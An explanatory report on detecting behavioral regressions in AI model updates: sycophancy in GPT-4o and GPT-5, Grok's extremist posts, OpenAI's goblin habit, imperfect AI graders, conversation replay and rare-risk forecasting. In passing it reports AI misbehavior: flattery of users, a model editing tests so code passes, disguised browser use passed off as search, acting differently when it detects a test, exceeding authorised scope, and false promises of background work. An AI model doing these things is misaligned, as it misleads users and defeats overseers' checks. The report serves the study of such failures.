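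There is good evidence that OpenAI kept several of these promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports sycophancy results from both offline tests and early A/B tests. GPT-5 also launched with several preset personalities. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that all of them met or exceeded its internal bar for reducing sycophancy.

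In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared two successive versions of ChatGPT's default model and introduced new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance. At the time of the April update, only research teams were working on emotional reliance.

OpenAI also announced at least one subtle change, making GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it felt too formal. In the announcement, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company told users to expect small touches such as "Good question" and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who started the thread was unsure whether the change would also affect products built on the model, and complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses.

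The most important promise is harder to check from outside, since the public may never learn about an update that OpenAI blocks because testers dislike its behavior.

### Whether sycophancy fell

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In A/B tests whose results OpenAI describes as preliminary, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

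The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, presumably the version in use after the rollback rather than the withdrawn update. If so, the version OpenAI went back to was still nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5 by OpenAI's own measure. There were also warning signs before the April update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. An A/B test against the previous version can show only whether a model has become more sycophantic, so it could not have revealed a problem that both versions shared.

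Using a sycophancy score as a reward has the same weakness as using thumbs-up ratings, because the model learns to do well on the score. If the grader detects only obvious flattery, training may leave subtler flattery in place. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that removing blatant sycophancy is a large improvement but warns that this approach could eventually produce sycophancy that users don't notice. OpenAI's measurement on real traffic is stronger evidence than its offline test, but it would miss the same subtle flattery if it used a similar grader.

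Independent benchmarks by Naveed and Fain found considerable sycophancy in a later model, GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, while a model that ignored the opinion would agree about 50% of the time. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed any difference. When users repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the model ended with the right one on 59.6% of questions, compared with 81.9% for the version instructed to be accurate.

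These figures can't show whether sycophancy rose or fell, because the study has no results for GPT-4o on the same tests. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and the researchers used it outside ChatGPT. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) warns that instructions and filters in a consumer product can change a model's answers, so tests that bypass the product may not match what users see.

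Measured sycophancy also depends on the benchmark. The same paper cites a comparison that found Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement and the least sycophantic on a test of social behavior such as validating the user. A company could therefore truthfully report a large improvement on one measure while another got worse. OpenAI's results are good evidence that the kind of sycophancy it measures declined between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they don't show how much of the wider problem remains.

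Users disagree about what counts as a fault. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people lost confidence in their own work after realising that ChatGPT would praise anything. Others valued the validation and credited it with improving their mental health. An average rating combines both groups, so the ratings of satisfied users can hide the harm to the rest.

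### A conspicuous failure and a subtle one

Some behavioral regressions are so obvious that the public finds them almost immediately. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Adolf Hitler and repeating antisemitic tropes in its public replies on the social network X.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI said a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted posts on X. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the instructions caused Grok to draw on users' existing posts even when those contained extremist views. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

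The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk also said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. If xAI was right about the old code, removing it would fix the problem, but the other explanations would require changing Grok's current instructions or the model. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

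xAI thanked X's millions of users for helping it identify the problem quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports. It also took steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Software can recognise praise for Hitler fairly easily, so a canary with such a filter could have caught this fault within minutes of the first offensive reply.

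A much subtler regression took OpenAI months to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started often mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company didn't find this especially alarming, because a single mention in an answer can be charming.

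If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before the launch, about 96,000 answers from each version would have been enough to detect the increase. ChatGPT produces far more answers than that, so sample size would not have been an obstacle, but someone would first have had to decide to track mentions of goblins.

The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that 66.7% of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of its responses. The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

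OpenAI had applied this reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers that didn't use that personality. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit stays in the setting where a model learned it. Reusing the model's own answers as training examples could then reinforce the habit. Offering a choice of personalities had been one of OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy, and training for it introduced a new unwanted behavior.

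OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first noticed the pattern. By comparison, Grok's fault lasted 16 hours before xAI intervened, and OpenAI began repairing the sycophantic GPT-4o about three days after its rollout started. The goblins did little harm, which partly explains the slow response. But a habit of giving slightly worse medical or financial advice could spread in the same way, and users would find it much harder to recognise.

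Retiring the personality did not remove the behavior from the next model. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but it still had to instruct GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins.

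## Whether model updates are harder to canary than other software

Engineers disagree about how well the usual release methods work for AI models. At a 2025 conference for reliability engineers, Brendan Burns of Microsoft said his team still monitors latency and failed requests for Azure Copilot, an AI assistant for the company's cloud, but that good numbers no longer show that the system is working. TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* (2025) also quotes Niall Murphy, a co-author of Google's best-known book on reliability, who thinks engineers now have to manage probabilities instead of deterministic behavior. Jacob Scott, an engineer at the same conference, pointed out that a team can still send known inputs through the whole system and check the outputs.

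Some advice for AI products is conventional. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a canary with 5% to 10% of traffic, 24 to 48 hours of monitoring, and an immediate rollback if user satisfaction or other measurements decline. Willison thought OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o read like a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

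Older machine learning systems mostly failed in the same ways as other software. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined the outages of one of Google's largest machine learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning. McGlohon (2021) classes 30% of them as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The faults that Anthropic reported in Claude in 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, since none of them came from retraining. But the Google study covered only failures that somebody noticed, and a slow decline in answer quality may never become an outage.

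Direct evidence on model canaries is scarce. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that canary research has mostly covered software evaluated by engagement or system metrics. The dispute therefore depends largely on several separate arguments of uneven quality.

### Nobody can specify every right answer

A software test compares a result with an expected result, which testers call an oracle. An online shop can look up the correct delivery charge for a parcel to Bremen, but no table lists the correct replies to a business owner who asks a model whether to expand. Even experts disagreed about replies in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

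Testers have faced this problem for decades. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces the idea of a "non-testable" program to a 1982 paper by Weyuker. As a workaround, Weyuker proposed running several systems that meet the same specification on the same inputs and investigating where they disagree. An operator can compare an old model with a new one this way, but an update is supposed to change some answers, so a disagreement isn't necessarily a fault.

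Search engines and recommender systems also lack exact right answers. Todd Underwood, who leads reliability at Anthropic, argues in Google Prodcast's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood* that the quality of a model's output is the only meaningful reliability target for such systems. His example is a fraud detector that responds normally but labels every payment as fraud, so the shop can't accept any money and the system might as well be down. In slides that predate ChatGPT, Underwood (2021) warned that model quality was hard to monitor and that the public was often first to notice an incident.

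Still, a recommender or a fraud detector has a narrower job than a chatbot. Jay Lees, an engineer at Meta, suggests judging AI systems by business results, such as how often people click on an advertisement, according to The New Stack's *LLMs Broke the SRE Runbook. Now What?* (2025). That works reasonably well for advertisements, but people ask a chatbot for recipes, code and marriage advice, and no single result measures how well it handles all of these. The lack of a specification therefore makes a chatbot much harder to check than the shop's delivery charges, and somewhat harder than a recommender.

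### What an imperfect grader costs

Operators often use another AI model to grade the answers. Burns's team used models to write tens of thousands of test cases and to judge the results. At the conference, an attendee asked how to stop a model from approving bad answers. Burns replied that models have no motive to create tests they know are bad. Murphy disputed this. Even without a motive, a grader can do harm by making mistakes.

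Suppose an update raises the share of conversations with some bad behavior from 0.1% to 0.2%. With a perfect grader, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the usual formula requires about 23,500 conversations per group. Now suppose the grader catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If θ is the true share of bad conversations, the share it flags, in the relationship used by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is

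0.8 × θ + 0.01 × (1 − θ).

The flag rate is 1.079% for the old model and 1.158% for the new one, a rise of only about 7% even though the bad behavior has doubled. Detecting that rise takes about 278,000 conversations per group, nearly twelve times as many.

| Bad conversations caught | Good conversations wrongly flagged | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 23,500 |
| 80% | None | 29,400 |
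| 80% | 0.1% | 54,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 182,000 |
| 80% | 1% | 278,000 |
| 20% | 1% | 4,400,000 |

At first, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the remaining bad cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about estimating the prevalence of rare violations, because there are so many good items that the grader could wrongly flag. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

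The last row of the table is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked customer transactions handled by AI agents. It estimates that when the judge flagged defects in 10% of cases, the true rate was between 29% and 56%, which implies that the judge caught only about 18% to 34% of defects.

An operator who knows a grader's error rates can use them to correct the measured rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. The correction removes the bias but not the noise, so the comparison still needs just as many conversations. The correction also fails if the grader misses every problem, as in one batch in *Catching One in Five*, because there are no flags to correct.

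Even a large sample doesn't help if the grader's error rate differs between the two models. Suppose the update changes only the model's style, and the new style raises the grader's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. The share of flagged conversations then rises by about 0.1 percentage points, more than the 0.08 points that a real doubling of the bad behavior would cause.

People can reduce the number of conversations needed by reading the flagged ones. If they removed every false alarm, 29,400 conversations per group would be enough, and they would have to read only about 660 in total. Real reviewers would make mistakes, but this would still save a small company a lot of time. A company whose canary handles 1,000 conversations a day would need nine months to collect the 278,000 required without human review. A company the size of OpenAI could collect that many quickly, so the grader's bias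 is the bigger problem there.

### Harm that takes weeks to appear

A two-day canary can't measure how a model affects people after a month of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions of an open-weight model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make some versions colder and others more relationship-seeking, with more humour, simulated emotion and apparent interest in the user.

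In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and their sadness grew slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were both the most appealing and the most likely to create attachment. An ordinary A/B test would therefore tend to favour these moderate versions, and a two-day test would also overestimate how much people would like them later.

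The trial is good evidence that first impressions can mislead, but weaker evidence of harm. Sadness grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Four weeks of use did not clearly improve participants' wellbeing, but attachment alone doesn't show that anyone was worse off.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports another four-week trial, with 981 people. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. People who used any chatbot more also tended to be lonelier, though this doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely, since lonely people may use chatbots more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider evidence on mental health as limited by small samples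 and a lack of long-term studies.

Ordinary software also has delayed faults, such as memory leaks and latent bugs, but engineers can often make them appear sooner, as Microsoft did with Azure Front Door. They can't speed up the effects of a model update that take a month to develop in a person's life.

Companies could keep a small group of users on the old model for longer. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so a four-week comparison would fit between them. Companies could also look for early warning signs. In a talk about training, Underwood says that model quality is the only true measure of success, but that measurements of it usually arrive too late, so engineers need faster proxies. Showing that a proxy predicts attachment would also take a long study. The delay is a serious problem for harms of this kind, but not for the many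 model faults that are visible in a single answer.

### Faults that affect only some people

Underwood worries about releasing a model that is "weird and dangerous for a very small subset of people" in unusual circumstances. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 0.07% rate, a 1% canary would include about 3,500 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania if the product had 500 million weekly users. If it had 100,000, the expected number in the canary would be less than one.

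Other software also has rare users, such as the owners of one old television model, but each request from the television usually identifies the device, so the operator can count its failures separately. A chatbot operator can only infer from the conversation whether a user is losing touch with reality, using a grader that makes mistakes. OpenAI notes that the signs may be subtle or spread across many messages.

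OpenAI has given ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise such risks. In internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. If a later update broke the summaries, an A/B test of user preferences would probably show no difference, even though the few people who needed them could be worse off.

ChatGPT's memory could similarly hide faults, because a test on a new account has no earlier conversations for the model to use. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to a participant's earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. These ratings don't measure sycophancy, but so far there is little evidence that memory is a major source of hidden faults. There is much better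 evidence that vulnerable users are hard to identify.

### The training target is also the check

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the sycophantic GPT-4o and to judge it, so the ratings weren't an independent check on the model. Crash reports normally don't have this problem in other software, because programmers don't automatically adjust the code thousands of times until it produces fewer of them.

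Using a signal to choose between updates can spoil it, even if no model is trained on it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company implicitly optimises for whatever it uses to make that choice. Suppose a company tests ten versions and keeps the one whose users return most often. Users return partly because a version is useful and partly because it encourages dependence. If these two qualities vary independently and matter equally, the winner will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on both. The company gets a model that is both more useful and more manipulative.

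Recommender systems have the same weakness if a company both trains and evaluates them on clicks. The problem also occurs in programming. Underwood remarks that an AI model asked to make code pass a test will often change the test instead, and that human engineers do this too.

An operator can keep some measurements out of training and use them only as checks. This helps, but if a check keeps blocking releases, engineers will adjust the model until it passes, and the check will gradually become another target. Changing the test cases regularly could slow this.

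New training data can cause a related problem when the relationship between inputs and right answers changes over time, a change researchers call concept drift. For example, if fraudsters invent a new trick and their payments go unnoticed, the next fraud detector may learn from records that list those payments as legitimate. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* warns that drift can corrupt the new version in this way while also shifting the data used to compare it with the old one. The new model might then beat an outdated predecessor and still perform poorly.

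This argument is strong when a company trains and tests its models on user approval, but the company could choose other signals.

### Random answers add less noise than they seem to

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but this makes little difference to the noise in a live canary comparison. If 1% of independent conversations go wrong, the count varies by the same amount whether the failures come from random word choices or differences between users. The standard sample-size formula already includes this variation.

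Randomness causes more trouble when engineers try to reproduce a fault, because the same prompt may fail once and then succeed. It also makes a pass mark harder to set for a small test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists setting reliable thresholds for non-deterministic systems as an open problem.

Models even have an advantage here, because an operator can give both versions the same prompts. If the two versions get different results on only a tenth of the tasks, detecting a fall in success from 70% to 67% takes about 860 tasks per version instead of 3,800. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) also made each model always choose its most probable token, so that the comparisons were repeatable. But users usually receive randomly sampled answers, so such a test can miss faults in the sampling.

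A model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave better in the test. That would be a reason to rely less on offline evaluations and more on canaries with real traffic.

### No small change to inspect

When programmers change how an online shop calculates delivery charges, testers know to check delivery charges. Retraining changes weights throughout a model, so a new reward for friendliness could also affect its answers about medicine or mathematics, which testers might not think to check.

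Sheng and Lu measured such side effects in five updates to small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but every update also made some previously correct answers wrong. On 164 programming problems, each update broke 10 to 17 of the old model's correct solutions. In another test, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while the new one chose the howler monkey.

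The researchers then looked for a warning sign that would predict which answers an update had broken. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence identified the broken answer in a pair of one broken and one unbroken answer 82% to 85% of the time, if the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Operators rarely know this, and without it the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not much better than guessing. Other signals worked better for programming and difficult mathematics, but none worked best for every task and update.

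They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which repaired some broken answers but lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three cases they highlight produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three programming problems.

These were small models without a separate reasoning stage, and their releases were usually months apart, so a minor update to a chatbot might break fewer answers. Search engines have a similar problem. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites research from 2012 showing that rankings can improve on average while results for individual queries get worse. Burns expects every change to Azure Copilot's prompts to improve some things and probably worsen others.

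A canary can stop a bad release without revealing its cause, so this argument mainly concerns what to test beforehand and what to repair afterwards. Repair can be slow when a bad update combines many small training changes, as OpenAI's updates often do. To find the change that caused the problem, engineers may have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different change each time. Underwood has said that most companies can't realistically record every version of the data, prompts and models needed to explain a fault.

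He suggests a simpler first step. If a model is bad from launch, the model itself is the likely cause. If it has worked for weeks and suddenly gets worse along with five other models, the cause is probably in the systems that serve them. This wouldn't identify the responsible training change, but engineers would know which team should investigate.

Updates may be harder to canary for companies that rent a model from a provider, because the provider can change the model without announcing a new version. The companies then have no canary or control group. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends that they run their own tests for each kind of risk, and reports early evidence that such tests find regressions that overall scores miss.

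### What is easier to inspect and undo

Models also have some advantages over other software. Their output is mostly readable text, and an operator who keeps it can later measure things about old releases that nobody measured at the time. If the shop kept its chatbot's conversations from March, it can still count in June how often they included a promise of free delivery, whereas it can't find out how long its pages took to load in March unless it recorded the times then.

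Privacy limits this advantage. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends removing sensitive details from logs and restricting access to them, since they could otherwise leak information users shared. Similar restrictions slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025.

Old weights are also easy to keep, and a company can restore them without rewriting any code, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, reported that machine learning engineers relied on model rollbacks. Ordinary releases can be harder to reverse, for example if the new version has already converted a database to a format the old one can't read.

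Restoring the old weights doesn't undo what happened while the new model was in use. Someone may already have left a job on its advice. Some users may also have grown attached to the version the company withdraws. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of people distressed by changes to their AI companions, though they call this evidence circumstantial.

The problem is greater for agents, which can act without waiting for a person. If an update makes the shop's agent issue refunds too readily, a rollback stops further refunds but doesn't bring back the money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests rolling back a release if the agent starts using its tools in an abnormal pattern. This could catch a sudden burst of refunds, but probably not a single email that sends a customer's address to the wrong person. Programmers usually decide in advance when ordinary software will send emails or make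 payments, but an agent chooses many of its own actions, so its operator has a harder time knowing which ones a rollback won't undo.

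## Ways to catch behavioral regressions in AI models

A rollback can't undo everything a bad model has done, so it is better to find a regression before users receive the new version. One way is to replay recorded conversations. The online shop could take 10,000 recent chats with its old chatbot, cut each one off after a randomly chosen customer message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader could then count how many of these replies promise free delivery.

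### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. An AI grader estimated how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or lying about tool use, would appear in the new model's replies. After the release, they checked the estimates by running the same grader on real replies.

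OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts made by replay were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. OpenAI also builds tests from difficult prompts, which are prompts in real traffic that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 cases in which the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance. Difficult prompts are useful for checking known weaknesses, but they are a poor sample of what users ask.

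For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was about as accurate overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each misbehavior would stay as common as in the previous model. Replay did better on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The large changes matter most, but operators learn which behaviors they affect only after the release.

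The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched those in real use, but some didn't, probably because the replay software generated text through a different pipeline from the one that served users. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A replay that bypasses the production servers would also miss faults in those servers, such as the ones that affected Claude in 2025.

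Replay makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each conventional evaluation they tried.

The method generates only one reply per conversation, so it also can't show how a user would respond or what the model would do next. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

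Outsiders can use a similar method with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with this data and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. They were much less accurate for agentic misbehavior, because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. The 19 behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll tracked don't include sycophancy as a separate category, so their forecasts could look good for a model like the sycophantic GPT-4o.

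### Replaying agents and testing models on staff

Agents are harder to replay because a real command could delete files or send data before the company knows whether the model is safe. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the result of each command. They gave it the original session, the code as it was then, examples of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

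They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. With all the information, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is about the same as guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions looked realistic to one model, but not that forecasts based on them were accurate.

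Employees can also use a new model for real work before customers do, which makes them an early canary group. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had restricted a model built for long tasks after incidents during internal use. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

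Internal use can reveal faults that develop over a long task, which a replay of single replies would probably miss. But an agent can also do damage inside a company, so staff need the same limits and monitoring as any other canary group. Staff may also miss faults because they are few and use the product in similar ways. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's users, only about two of a company's 3,000 employees would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code without noticing the bug that deleted its reasoning.

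### Testing the live service continuously

Some faults begin after a release or exist only on certain servers. An operator can find them by regularly sending the live service a fixed set of questions with known answers and tracking the share it answers correctly. Anthropic promised to run such tests after faults in how it served its models.

Operators can detect a routing fault with far fewer questions if they send them directly to each kind of server. Suppose again that the right servers complete 90% of tasks, the wrong ones complete 80%, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong ones. Detecting the problem through normal routing takes about 2.2 million answers from each version. If the operator sends the same questions directly to each kind of server, about 200 per kind are enough. But the questions must include the kind that exposes the fault. At Anthropic, short requests did badly on servers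 configured for long ones, so a test that sent only long requests to those servers would have missed the fault.

Cost is a greater problem for outsiders. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, an independent project that tested five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company could easily afford that, but a test made up of questions with a single right answer would reveal little about flattery or tone.

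### Grading and grouping real conversations

Users' conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had caused this, explained what it had done wrong, and grouped similar cases. In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, the user's request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows, so the user lost data.

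Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges also found known differences between models without hints, for example that GPT-5 sounded less warm than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. Finding known differences is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many unknown problems the method would find or miss.

Searching for violations only in conversations where the user's mood worsens could miss most of them. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. There are then 200 violations in the first group and 900 in the second, so the search finds at most about 18% of them. This method is especially unsuitable for detecting sycophancy, which usually improves the user's mood.

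Anthropic's Clio can group conversations before anyone has noticed a problem. As *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describe, a model first extracts features of each chat, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. The software then groups chats with similar features, another model summarises each group, and a final model checks the summaries for private information. Analysts can start with a broad category such as writing assistance and move down to more specific ones. To look for a regression, an operator could run Clio before and after an update and see which groups have grown.

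To protect privacy, Clio drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. In a sample of one million chats, a problem that affects one in 50,000 would appear in only 20, so Clio would drop it. The sample would need at least 2.5 million chats to keep it. Removing the limit would reveal more rare problems but also expose more about individual users. *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

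Whether Clio reveals a regression also depends on which feature it uses to group chats. If it groups them by topic, a verbal habit such as OpenAI's goblins would be spread across all the groups and might not stand out in any.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability that a prompt will produce a bad reply, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of only recording whether it did. Even if a test of 1,000 prompts produces no bad replies, these estimates can show which prompts were most likely to produce one.

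The next step is to estimate how risky the worst prompt will be when users send many more of them. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is

−log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit such a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

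An invented example shows the effect. Write p as 10⁻ᵏ, so that a smaller k means a greater risk. A straight line in the scores means that k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line gives a k of 4 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 3 for the riskiest in 1,000. The factor is then 0.75:

| Number of prompts | k for the riskiest prompt | Probability of a bad reply |
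|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

In the main experiments, the prompts asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

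An error of up to a factor of ten is acceptable for judging whether a danger is remote, but far too large to show that an update has doubled a risk. The forecasts also depend heavily on just ten prompts. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when users start asking for different things.

Measuring very small probabilities takes a lot of computation, because a reply with a probability of one in 10,000 usually takes thousands of attempts to appear even once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) needs fewer attempts because it samples replies from a less safe version of the model, created by adjusting the model's internal calculations. It then weights each reply by how much less likely the original model is to give it.

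Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 10% in the unsafe version and 0.01% in the original, so each appearance counts as 0.001. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate for the original is

50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. The study reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. The weak point is any harmful reply that the original model sometimes gives and the unsafe version almost never does, because the sample probably won't include it.

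### Keeping some users on the old model

To catch harms that take weeks to develop, a company can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old model after moving everyone else to the new one. It can then compare the two groups on outcomes that change slowly, such as whether people still use the product, how often they complain, or how they answer a survey about loneliness.

The precision depends mostly on the size of the held-back group. Suppose a company holds back 1% of its users, and 60% of users are still active after ten weeks. With 500 million users, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 percentage points, but with 100,000 users the difference would have to be more than 4 points.

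If the company releases three more updates in those ten weeks, the comparison shows their combined effect but not which one was responsible. People who dislike the old model may leave, so the company has to count everyone it originally assigned to the group. It may also have to end the test early if the new model fixes a serious safety problem.

### Detecting a change from outside

A business that rents a model through an API can check for unannounced changes itself. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to do this by giving the same prompts to the model at different times and comparing the replies. If the model's weights are public, the business can instead compare the API's replies with those from a copy it trusts.

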